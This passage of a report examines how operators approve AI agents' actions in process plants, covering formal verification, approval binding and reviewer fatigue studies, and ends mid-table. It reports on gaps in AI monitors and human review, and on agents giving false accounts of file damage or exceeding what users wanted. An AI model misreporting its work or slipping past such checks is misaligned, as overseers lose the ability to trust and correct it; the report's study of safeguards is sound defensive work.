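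When the plant is running steadily, a reviewer who can only approve or refuse can keep out every bad action, even from an agent with 10^13 options, if the reviewer can tell which actions are bad. Ashby's law doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when no column of the table repeats an outcome. Every refusal leaves the plant running as before, so the "refuse" column is full of repeats. The law doesn't cover whether anybody can tell which actions are bad.

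Ashby gave a more general version of the law that allows for repeated outcomes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states that a popular stronger version, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, "does not hold in general". Buffering absorbs some of the variety without the controller responding. In a plant, a half-empty tank does this, as does a control loop that corrects a small error before anybody notices.

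Ashby's law applies more strongly during an upset. Refusing the agent's proposals then does not keep the plant as it was, because each disturbance continues to its own outcome. Under the law, a regulator's capacity also cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. Picking one of 10^13 combinations takes about 43 bits, and a yes or no supplies at most one. The operator can block the agent's choice but cannot specify a better one, so any skill in the response has to come from the agent. Operators who are expected to control an upset therefore also need to be able to change a proposal, act directly or switch the agent off.

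### Ruling out most of the space

An obvious objection to this counting is that competent people do not enumerate their options. A driver does not consider every possible position of the steering wheel, and an operator knows that most of the 10^13 combinations are irrelevant, absurd or equivalent to one another. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* offers some support for this objection, since Ashby held that large systems are hard to regulate mainly because of the variety of the disturbances, in most cases, and not because of size in itself.

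The objection is right about many processes, and the number of cases a reviewer must check depends on how the setpoints interact. In the example plant, if each setpoint could be judged by itself, a reviewer would have 200 values to check. If setpoints interacted only in pairs, there would be 45 pairs with 400 combinations each, or 18,000 combinations in total.

| How the setpoints interact | Cases to check | Time at one a second |
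|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 200 | About 3 minutes |
| Only in pairs | 18,000 | 5 hours |
| In groups of up to three | 960,000 | 11 days |
| In any combination | About 10^13 | 325,000 years |

Known physical relationships further reduce the number of cases a reviewer has to check. If the reactor has enough room at 75 percent full to survive a pump failure, it also has enough at 65 percent, so the reviewer only has to check the highest level. Experience helps too, because an operator who has raised the reactor temperature by four degrees a hundred times has good evidence of what will happen the next time.

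These shortcuts work best when the process is slow, its parts affect each other little, and the operator has seen the situation before. For example, when a waterworks fills a reservoir overnight, the level changes over hours, few other things depend on it, and conditions are much like the previous night's. A reviewer there can judge a proposed pumping schedule without knowing anything about the combinations it excludes.

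Actions are harder to review when units are closely connected. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) note in *From Detection to Action* that flows of energy, material and information link the parts of a process plant so tightly that small disturbances can spread between them. The effects may appear far from the cause. In one simulation in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a pump feeding a reactor failed, and more than an hour later the plant stopped because the reflux drum, on the far side of the distillation column, had run low. A reviewer who watched only the reactor would have missed the connection.

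Faults can remove the structure that the reviewer relies on. In the example plant, the pressure controller compensates each time operators add steam to the reboiler, so the column pressure stays steady and they may come to believe that extra steam does not affect it. When the cooling water valve reaches its limit, the controller can no longer compensate, and steam and pressure start to move together. Bainbridge described a related problem, in which automatic control hides a developing failure by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control.

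Unusual sequences are a problem because experience covers only what people have already done. To find savings, an agent may try settings that operators have avoided or never considered. Some of these will be improvements, but the operator's record of safe changes does little to help identify them. This experience can also be lost over time. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. An operator who has only approved an agent's setpoints has had less opportunity to learn which combinations can be ignored.

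### Proving properties of control logic

Software can check far more of the possible cases in control logic than a human reviewer can. In formal verification, an engineer states a property, such as "the feed valve is never open while the high-level signal is on", and a tool tries to prove that no sequence of inputs can violate it. If a violation exists, the tool can return a counterexample, which is a specific sequence of inputs that violates the property.

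One method, k-induction, has two steps. The tool first proves that the property holds for the first few scans after startup, say three. It then proves that whenever the property has held for three scans in a row, it must also hold in the next. Together these steps prove that the property holds in every scan, however long the PLC runs. The tool treats each input and timer as an unknown and checks all its possible values at once, so it doesn't have to list the states one by one.

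In *ESBMC-PLC+*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) used this method on a traffic light program with eight timers. Each timer can hold 32,768 values, which gives more than 10^36 theoretical combinations. Their tool proved all eight of the program's safety properties in 0.187 seconds. An established tool, nuXmv, had not finished after two minutes with either of the two methods they tried.

Another way to make the problem manageable is to leave out whatever cannot affect the property being checked, much as an experienced operator does. For its 600-line program, CERN reduced the number of potential states from 10^218 to 10^36, and then to 10^10 for one requirement, which took half a second to check.

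There is strong evidence that formal verification works for simple interlocks. In *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) ran two tools with unrelated methods on 12 interlock programs, each in a correct and a faulty version. Both tools gave the right answer on all 24 versions. A plant can use such tools to check whether an AI-written edit has broken an interlock, and get a better answer than it would from an engineer reading the code.

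An AI system can also use the counterexamples to repair its own programs. Kersting and Benndorf cite an early system that combined feedback from a compiler, a grammar checker and a verifier, and raised the success rate of generated programs from 47 to 72 percent.

### Where a proof stops

A proof covers only the properties someone thought to state. Dantas and colleagues used two public collections of sabotaged programs for their benchmark, mostly for water treatment. The obvious property to check was that the interlocks controlled the valves correctly, and every sabotaged program would have passed. The saboteurs had left the valve logic alone and added a loop that would run forever once a sensor reached a certain value, preventing the PLC from completing its scans. The researchers had to read the sabotaged code to find the right property to check, which was that every scan finishes.

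The properties themselves can also be wrong. One example in *ESBMC-PLC+* is a program that runs one motor, stops it and then starts a second. It is checked against two properties: the motors must never run together, and the second motor must never run while the first is stopped. The tool found a violation of the second property, which the paper reports as a real safety defect. But together the two properties forbid the second motor from ever running, so any program that did its job would fail. Reviewers who approve a change because "all properties passed" therefore need to read the properties, which are at least much shorter than the program.

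The tool's model of the program may also be wrong. An earlier version of the same software ignored timers in some graphical programs. In its model of one traffic light program, the orange light never came on, and the safety properties held only because almost nothing happened. Dantas and colleagues corrected this, but timers still cause problems. When they converted timer programs from one format to another for the benchmark, some of the expected answers no longer applied, because the tools differed in how they modeled a standard timer's behavior from scan to scan.

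The pump delay in the example plant depends on that kind of timer. Suppose an engineer has recorded a requirement that the standby pump start after two seconds of low pressure. If an agent changes the delay to twenty seconds, a verifier should reject the edit and show a case where the pump starts late. This check takes no operator time, but it works only if the agent cannot also edit the requirement.

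The verifier cannot determine whether twenty seconds is acceptable, because that depends on how fast the reactor fills, and the program does not include the reactor. These tools usually assume that a sensor can return any value, so a proof covers broken sensors as well as working ones. But this also means that an engineer cannot prove a statement about the process, such as "the reactor never passes 90 percent", from the control logic alone. The engineer would have to add a model of the reactor, and the proof would then depend on the accuracy of that model.

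Practical coverage is still incomplete. The main tool accepted only 45 of the benchmark's 83 program versions, mostly because it could not read the formats of the others. It gave the expected answer on 43 and an inconclusive result on the other two. Many of the programs are small. The tool also does not support decimal numbers in ladder diagrams, a common graphical PLC language, and a refinery uses decimal numbers for nearly every temperature and flow. CERN has used a different verifier in production since 2019, so the method is not confined to laboratories, but a plant would need to check that a tool can handle its own programs.

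This kind of verification is also limited to the PLC's program and does not cover the AI model that chooses the setpoints. It can prove that an interlock will block a forbidden command whatever the agent sends, but permitted commands can still cause problems. In the plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, the setpoint ranges limit what an agent may request but do not guarantee that the process will stay within safe limits. Testing a sample of the agent's choices in simulation can help, but mainly with failures common enough to appear in the sample.

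## The gap between what the reviewer sees and what the system changes

An approval request usually shows the operator a sentence or a command, but the action may change much more than the text mentions. An operator can therefore study the request carefully and still not see everything the action would change.

Suppose the example plant also makes a second product, for which the reactor runs at 78 °C and has a recorded upper limit of 84 °C. An agent asks the operator to approve this action: "Raise the reactor temperature setpoint from 78 to 81 °C." The operator approves it because the new value is three degrees below the limit, and an hour later five things are different.

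| What changed | Before | After | In the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature setpoint | 78 °C | 81 °C | Yes |
| Ramp rate | 0.5 °C a minute | 3 °C a minute | No |
| High-temperature alarm | 82 °C | 85 °C | No |
| Starting temperature saved for the next run | 78 °C | 81 °C | No |
| Column's cooling water valve | 60 percent open | 70 percent open | No |

### Five parts of the gap

A request can mislead an operator in five ways:

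1. The description differs from the command, so the operator reads one thing and the software sends another.
2. The command differs from its effects, because other values and equipment respond to it.
3. The plant changes between approval and execution, so the action no longer does what the operator expected.
4. The approval covers more than the request showed, because the software treats it as permission for other actions too.
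5. The screen differs from the physical process, usually because a sensor is wrong.

In the example, the agent's command set both the temperature and the ramp rate, which is how fast the controller moves from the old setpoint to the new one. The agent's sentence didn't mention the ramp rate. At the new rate, the controller makes the change in one minute instead of six, which makes the reactor more likely to overshoot, and it will make later temperature changes just as fast.

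The command did not mention the alarm, the saved starting temperature or the column. The alarm moved because the control logic keeps it four degrees above the setpoint. It is now set at 85 °C, so it will not sound until the reactor is past its recorded limit. The logic also saves the latest setpoint for the next run, which will start at 81 °C although no one proposed that. The load on the column rose because the hotter reactor makes more of the light product that leaves the top of the column as vapor, so the column needs more cooling water.

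When the operator approved the change, the cooling water valve had enough room to open further. On a hot afternoon, the valve might already have been 95 percent open, without enough room left, and everything in the request would still have been true.

The scope of the approval also matters. If the software records the approval as permission to adjust the reactor temperature for the rest of the shift, the agent can set it to 83 °C at midnight without asking again.

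Finally, the temperature sensor may read two degrees low. The liquid would then have risen from 80 to 83 °C while the screen showed a rise from 78 to 81. The alarm uses the same sensor, so it would not sound until the liquid reached 87 °C, three degrees over the limit.

### What pilots missed

The airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* preferred to approve their automation's actions. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested how well pilots could do this. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control instructions on matters such as route and altitude. Each scenario contained a different conflict, which the pilots had to notice to refuse the proposed action or step in.

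The conflicts were of two types defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break another restriction or be impossible, like a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries out the instruction in a different way. In the example plant, a request to raise the reactor to 86 °C would be a goal conflict, and the alarm that moves with the setpoint is an implementation conflict.

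Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how such a miss can happen. When pilots select a new landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions programmed for the descent, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet those restrictions. Pilots tend to look for the changes they expect, so they check the runway and often miss the deletion. Similarly, an operator who watches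 the reactor settle at 81 °C has confirmed the expected effect and has no particular reason to check the alarm limit.

The experiment also compared graphic and text displays. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, does not list the choice between them among the main causes of poor detection. But the layout of the information did matter. Nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. An approval screen that lists forty controller values in small type could fail in the same way, even if every value is correct.

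When the system loaded clearances automatically, pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, they responded late or in the wrong way, for example by troubleshooting an autopilot they presumed was faulty. An operator who approves setpoints without entering them could similarly lose track of the current values.

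The dissertation also links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and, surprisingly, to low trust in the automation. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were less likely than either newer or more experienced pilots to notice the automation behaving inappropriately. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it.

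Asking a second person to confirm the action may not help much. Olson notes that a second crew member catches relatively few errors, because both pilots have a similar picture of the situation. Two operators who read the same incomplete request also have a similar picture.

These results come from 30 pilots and scenarios that all contained a conflict, so they do not measure how often automation surprises its users in ordinary work. Except during an upset, plant operators usually have more time than pilots on a descent, but they also watch for the effects they expect. The finding about unexpected extra effects therefore probably applies to control rooms, although the size of the problem there is unknown.

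### Approving a command without seeing its effects

Software users have similar trouble with coding agents, which run commands on their computers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

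User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some reports had both problems.

A short command can trigger many actions that the reviewer doesn't see. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever instructions the file contains. Similarly, a plant command such as "run startup sequence 4" may open a dozen valves. An operator who knows the sequence well can approve it sensibly, provided nobody has edited it since they learned it.

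Zhong and colleagues also show how one approval can apply to later actions. When a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file, Codex displayed a script and offered an option to approve it and not be asked again about the editing command it used. Choosing that option also approves later edits that the user has not seen.

The agents were a poor source of information about what had gone wrong. In reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent of cases and gave a false account in another 11 percent. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10 percent found out later. An operator should not rely on the agent's confirmation that a change went as planned.

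The study shows that people approve commands whose effects they cannot see, sometimes with bad results. Because it collected reports of trouble, it cannot show what share of approvals go wrong. A plant operator would at least recognize most equipment names, but a plant could have more hidden connections.

As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user has reviewed them. The user sees which files the agent added, altered, renamed or deleted, and then keeps or discards the changes. The agent cannot make the changes permanent itself. Some actions, such as reading a secret key, cannot be undone, so YoloFS can ask the user before allowing that kind of access.

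YoloFS also shows the agent what each command has changed. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, agents mistook the side effects for part of the job, but YoloFS still held them for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the user less.

A plant can borrow part of this design. The setpoint, ramp rate, alarm limit and saved starting temperature are numbers in a controller, so software can show all four changes before any takes effect. The extra steam and vapor are physical effects that can't be held in a temporary area, so the operator needs a prediction of them, usually from a simulation of the plant.

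### When the reading itself is wrong

A request can list every change and still mislead the operator if it rests on a bad measurement. In November 2026, etn.se, a Swedish electronics news site, reported on a test by the research institute RISE. AI agents monitored a timber-drying kiln in a simulated sawmill, diagnosed faults and requested actions within preset limits. When a humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the models identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm sounded.

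Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, pointed out that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see. The same is true of the operator. If an agent had asked permission to adjust the kiln, the operator would have seen the same false humidity reading on the request, the trend and the main screen. All three displays relied on one faulty sensor, so their agreement would not have been independent evidence that the reading was correct.

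RISE's researchers are working on giving agents more context for each reading, including what the sensor measures, in what unit, where it sits and which values are reasonable. A temperature of 50 °C, for example, can be normal in a timber kiln but a sign of a serious fault in a cooling system. This context should help an agent recognize an absurd reading, but it may not reveal a slow drift, because a drifting sensor can stay within the reasonable range.

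Detecting drift usually requires a separate measurement. At a sawmill, someone could weigh a sample of the timber to see how much water it has lost. In the example plant, a second temperature sensor would expose the two-degree error, unless it had drifted in the same direction. A change in the amount of steam needed to keep the reactor at 78 °C would also suggest drift, although dirt on the heating surface could cause a change too.

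The RISE test shows that a sensor fault can do damage without triggering an alarm. Operators who checked the process only after an alarm would have missed the fault in this test. The test covered one simulated process, so it does not establish how often AI agents miss such faults.

### Building the request from the command

The most direct way to make the description match the command is to stop the agent from writing the description. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that if the agent writes it, the reviewer approves a description rather than an action.

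A separate program can write the request instead. It would sit between the agent and the controller, where the agent cannot alter it, and work as follows:

1. The agent submits the exact command, including every value it wants to set.
2. The program reads the current values from the controller.
3. It looks up which other values the control logic will change as a result.
4. It displays the old and new values together, with a warning if any of them crosses a recorded limit.

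For the temperature change, this would produce the first four rows of the table above, with a warning that the alarm will be set above the reactor's 84 °C limit. The operator might still want the extra three degrees, but would probably ask an engineer to fix the alarm first.

Looking up the dependent values is the hard part. The program can find the link between the setpoint and the alarm if both are in the same controller and it can read the controller's logic. It may miss a link that runs through another supplier's equipment, or a report that a spreadsheet calculates from the saved temperature. The plant's engineers would have to map these connections and keep the map up to date.

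The screen can still show the agent's explanation for the change, as long as it labels the explanation as the agent's. Operators need a reason to judge the action against, and that reason may reveal a mistake that the numbers do not. For example, if the agent's reason is that the higher temperature will reduce steam use, an operator who knows the reactor may disagree.

The request should also include steps for reversing the change. In etn.fi's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa*, a Finnish article on AI in industrial networks, Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania says that an AI system should present a plan for undoing a change before making it. In the example, setting the temperature back to 78 °C would also restore the alarm and the saved value, since both follow the setpoint. The ramp rate would stay at 3 °C a minute unless the plan also included resetting it.

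All this gives the operator more to read, and people read repeated prompts less and less carefully. The unexpected effects should therefore come first, because Olson and Sarter's pilots missed those most often.

### Tying the approval to one action and one plant state

An accurate request is not enough if the software can then run something else, or run the right command at the wrong time. Binding is meant to prevent this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe EffectMatch, a tool that binds approvals in business software and also checks the results. In their main example, an agent marks an invoice as paid. EffectMatch handles this in six steps:

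1. Before the agent acts, the application responsible for the task lists the changes it will accept. Here the list has one entry: the invoice goes from "pending" to "paid".
2. EffectMatch ties the approval to that list, to the current state of the data and to a single execution, and gives it an expiry time. A cryptographic code on the record exposes any later alteration.
3. Before running the action, it checks that the approval is still current and marks it as used. If the vendor has gone onto a blocklist in the meantime, the approval is no longer valid.
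4. It runs the action provisionally, in a database transaction that it can still cancel, and collects all the resulting changes.
5. It compares the changes with the list and makes them permanent only if the two match.
6. It records the outcome, and any later task that depends on the invoice has to wait for that record.

Suppose the database automatically adds a notification whenever an invoice is marked paid. The database reports success, but EffectMatch finds two changes where the list has one, and cancels both. This comparison works only if EffectMatch can detect everything the action might change. Before running the action, EffectMatch therefore checks that it can observe or block every way the action could cause a lasting change. If it cannot, it does not run the action.

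The agent does not write the list or report the result. Zhang and colleagues note that if it did, it would be checking its own work.

Limiting each approval to one use matters most for relative commands. If a network fault causes the software to send "set the temperature to 81 °C" twice, the second copy changes nothing. If it sends "raise the temperature by three degrees" twice, the setpoint goes to 84 °C, the reactor's recorded limit, instead of 81 °C. EffectMatch counts an approval as used even if the system crashes halfway, so a restart cannot repeat the action. Somebody then has to find out whether the action happened before approving another attempt.

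Tying an approval to the state of the plant takes more judgment than tying it to the state of a database. An invoice stays "pending" until somebody changes it, but a plant's readings move every second. An approval that required identical readings would lapse before the operator had let go of the mouse. The engineers have to choose which conditions matter and how far each may move. For the temperature change, they might require that:

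- the setpoint is still 78 °C
- the reactor is between 55 and 65 percent full
- the cooling water valve is less than 80 percent open
- the reactor and column have no active alarms
- no more than ten minutes have passed since the approval

The software would check these conditions just before sending the command. On the hot afternoon, with the valve 95 percent open, it would block the command and ask the operator again. But if the engineers had left the valve off their list, the command would run, and the record would show a valid approval.

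The expiry time protects against some of what they forget, since less can change in ten minutes than in four hours. But if the expiry time is very short, more approvals lapse and the operator has to answer the same request again.

Unlike a database update, which takes effect almost at once, a temperature change takes time. At the original ramp rate, the reactor's setpoint would move for six minutes, and a condition that held at the start could fail partway through. If that happens, the controller should hold the setpoint where it is and tell the operator. It should not return automatically to 78 °C, because that would be another change while the plant is already behaving unexpectedly.

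### Comparing the result with the approval

Zhang and colleagues tested whether comparing results catches errors that checking the command misses. On three database tasks, they left the submitted command unchanged but made the database add an extra change, drop a row or alter a value. A rule that checked only the visible command accepted all 27 faulty results, while EffectMatch, which compares results, rejected them all. Both methods completed every fault-free run.

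They then tested EffectMatch on 12 business tasks from shopping, customer support and travel, working out the correct result for each in advance from the request, the initial data and the business rules. Faults produced 117 wrong results. A conventional safeguard, which cancels the work if a tool reports an error, accepted all of them, while EffectMatch accepted none. In 27 runs, a duplicated command still left the data as approved. EffectMatch accepted all 27, while the conventional safeguard unnecessarily canceled 12.

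In a larger test on 206 tasks, EffectMatch again accepted every correct run and no wrong result. This test is weaker evidence of practical use, because the researchers took the expected results from earlier correct runs. It shows that the comparison works when somebody supplies the right answer, but supplying that answer may take most of the effort in a plant.

The protection the comparison gives also depends on the system the agent is changing. A database can hold a change for inspection before it becomes permanent. Some online services cannot hold a change, but they can be set up to accept requests only through a gateway that builds each one from the approved list. With other services, EffectMatch can only examine the evidence afterwards. If the result is wrong, or if there is too little evidence to tell, EffectMatch stops the tasks that depend on that result, but it cannot undo what has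 already happened.

In a plant, software can check some effects of an action before they happen and others only afterwards. It can work out the new controller values, compare them with the approved ones and refuse to write them if the alarm limit would change unexpectedly. It can check the heat in the reactor only after the action. If the column pressure starts to rise, this check can stop the agent from increasing the feed next, but it cannot remove the steam already supplied.

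The expected result also has to allow a range, because the process never settles on exactly one value. The operator might approve a temperature between 80.5 and 81.5 °C within fifteen minutes, with no peak above 82 °C, and a cooling water valve less than 80 percent open after an hour. The controller values must match the approved ones exactly, which the software can check in seconds. Checking the effect on the column takes the full hour, and the agent should wait that long before taking any action that relies on it.

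Even after an hour, the cause of a change may be unclear. EffectMatch locks the data it is comparing so that nothing else can alter it, but operators can't do this with a distillation column. If the valve opens to 85 percent, the cause may be the extra vapor, warmer cooling water, or a change in the feed. The software should report such a result as uncertain and let an operator investigate, which is more useful than a false match or an automatic reversal.

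Any error in the measurements also affects the comparison. If the sensor reads two degrees low, the screen shows the approved 81 °C while the liquid is at 83 °C.

### An accurate picture of a bad action

Binding ensures that the plant gets exactly what the operator approved, even if that is a harmful setpoint.

A clearer display does not reliably solve this either. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) reports an experiment in which an automated aid recommended maneuvering left or right and was sometimes wrong. Participants followed 75.3 percent of its correct recommendations and 56.6 percent of its wrong ones, so they caught some of the errors. Those with a more transparent version of the aid followed 60.6 percent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.3 percent for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and with only eight wrong recommendations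 per person, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result does not support the idea that people will reject bad advice once they can see more of how the system works.

Suppose that running the example plant's reactor at 81 °C is safe but halves the life of its catalyst, an expensive material that speeds up the reaction. The request shows the right values, the approval applies only to this action, the plant is in the right state, and an hour later every reading is within the approved range. The readings will not show the damage for months. Only a reviewer who knows how the temperature affects the catalyst, and has time to think of it before approving, can stop this change.

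## Reviewer fatigue

Reviewer fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as the number of reviews grows, whatever the cause. For example, an operator who knows that a setpoint of 81 °C shortens the catalyst's life may refuse it at the start of a shift but approve it sixty requests later. The remedy depends on the cause, because a rest break helps a tired operator but not one who has learned that requests are nearly always harmless.

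### Why reviewers check less

Reviewers can become less careful for at least six reasons, and several can operate at once.

| Cause | What happens | What should restore scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Long hours or lost sleep make all work worse, including reviewing | Sleep, or a shorter shift |
| Vigilance decline | Attention drifts during a long, uneventful watch, even in a rested person | A break, or a different task |
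| Habituation | The reviewer stops responding to a prompt they have seen many times | A prompt that looks or works differently |
| Automation bias | The reviewer accepts advice because it comes from a machine, and overlooks readings that contradict it | Making a judgment before seeing the advice |
| Rare targets | A reviewer who almost never meets a bad request tends to miss one when it comes | Meeting bad requests more often |
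| Justified trust | A good record gives the reviewer a reason to check less | Evidence that the system has become less reliable |

On a night shift with one request an hour, the main risks are tiredness, declining vigilance and failure to spot rare targets. Forty requests an hour make habituation more likely. Automation bias can affect even the first request of the day, so it contributes to fatigue only if it grows with the number of reviews.

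Reviewers can also be right to check less. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models of monitoring in which people attend to information according to its expected value and the effort needed to get it. An operator whose agent has proposed a thousand good setpoints may reasonably spend less time checking the next one and more time on a pump that is making an unusual noise.

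A rising approval rate can reflect either habituation or justified trust. Suppose an operator who used to approve 90 of every 100 proposals now approves 98. If the agent has improved and only two proposals are bad, the operator may be refusing exactly those two. If ten are still bad, the operator is approving at least eight of them. Distinguishing these cases requires an independent estimate of the number of bad proposals, for example from re-examining a random sample.

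That count shows whether the operator is missing bad proposals, but not why. To find out, a plant could give two groups of operators the same number of requests in a simulator and let only one group see its agent make mistakes. If operators check less because they justifiably trust the agent, the group that has seen mistakes should keep checking. If they check less because of habituation, scrutiny should fall at about the same rate in both groups.

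### Anthropic's tester experiment

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that tested how closely users of its coding agent, Claude Code, check permission requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment where the agent asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

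The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. A separate AI classifier that judges each action blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

Fatigue therefore explains only part of the result. Even early in a session, testers approved about five dangerous commands in six. They may have arrived already used to approving such requests, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The fall from 17 to 5 percent could also reflect differences between testers, because Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the testers who had seen 50 requests before the dangerous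 command appeared may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much a person adds to an automated check. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A plant that puts an operator behind an automated check should not assume the operator will catch much of what the check misses.

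The comparison calls for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had no project of their own to protect. The classifier's false alarms also matter, since a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. But it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

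Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although people caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in its experiment. The experiment measured review by testers who answered dozens of prompts while trying to finish another task, not review by an engineer who sets aside half an hour for one important change.

The classifier's score would apply to a plant less well than the testers' failure would. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous as written, but the safety of a setpoint depends on the state of the plant. In the design Anthropic described, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the output of the agent's tools, partly so that hostile text in a file cannot mislead it. A similar classifier in a control room would not receive the plant's readings unless engineers supplied them separately.

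### Seven months of code review

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed real reviewers for longer. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a program) written by AI agents for public software projects. The reviewers made 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal parts.

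The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4 percent in the last, while the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less approving, and the rest did not change.

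Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, for four reasons:

- Approval rose with each reviewer's own experience more than with the date, so the steady release of better agents does not seem to explain it.
- The typical size of the proposed changes did not shrink.
- Reviewers had not become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June.
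- Comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most.

The fourth reason is weaker than it looks, because better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. Code quality could also improve with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date, if people learn which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

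The study did not measure how long reviewers spent reading. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. This includes time in the queue, so a reviewer who leaves a request overnight and then approves it in ten seconds looks slow.

A plant could judge the quality of an agent's changes more easily than a software project could, at least for setpoints. Its control system usually stores past readings, so an engineer can check a week later whether each approved change did what the agent had predicted. A rising approval rate is less worrying if the predictions are as accurate as before, but if they have become worse, the operators are probably not looking closely enough.

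*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people, which asked software practitioners how they decide on an agent's requests. Of the survey respondents, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Just under half said they read requests carefully, and about a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring".

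The interviews also point to time pressure, which can reduce scrutiny of the first request as much as the fiftieth. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and reading none of the code. In a plant upset, time pressure and extra requests occur together, so it would be hard to tell from the approval log which one caused a mistake.

About 32 percent of respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had worked reliably, which could be justified trust rather than carelessness. And 76.6 percent said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. These figures are self-reported, however, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved commands that should have received the same extra care.

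Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of preference. This matters for any system that uses past answers to decide what to ask about. Suppose the example plant's agent stops asking about reflux changes because the operator has approved the last 200. If the operator stopped reading after the first 50, the other 150 are poor evidence that they would approve the next change after thinking about it.

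### A model of limited attention

If reviewers become less careful with every request, asking them about a harmless action leaves less attention for a dangerous one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how more review could therefore reduce safety.

In the simulation, a program called a guard gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score. It lets the low-scoring actions run and sends the others to a simulated reviewer. A dangerous action can get through if the guard doesn't send it for review or if the reviewer approves it. Sending more actions for review makes the first failure less likely and the second more likely.

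The simulated reviewer follows a simple formula, in which load is the number of reviews so far and 25 is the reviewer's capacity:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − 25))

Reliability is 1 for the first 25 reviews, so the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further review lowers reliability by 0.02, to 0.6 at 45 reviews and 0.2 at 65, where it stays. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly over 65 reviews, the reviewer would catch about 75 percent of them overall, but would have only a 20 percent chance of catching one in the 65th review.

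Turan varied the share of actions that the guard sent for review and repeated the simulation for reviewers with different capacities.

| Capacity (reviews) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
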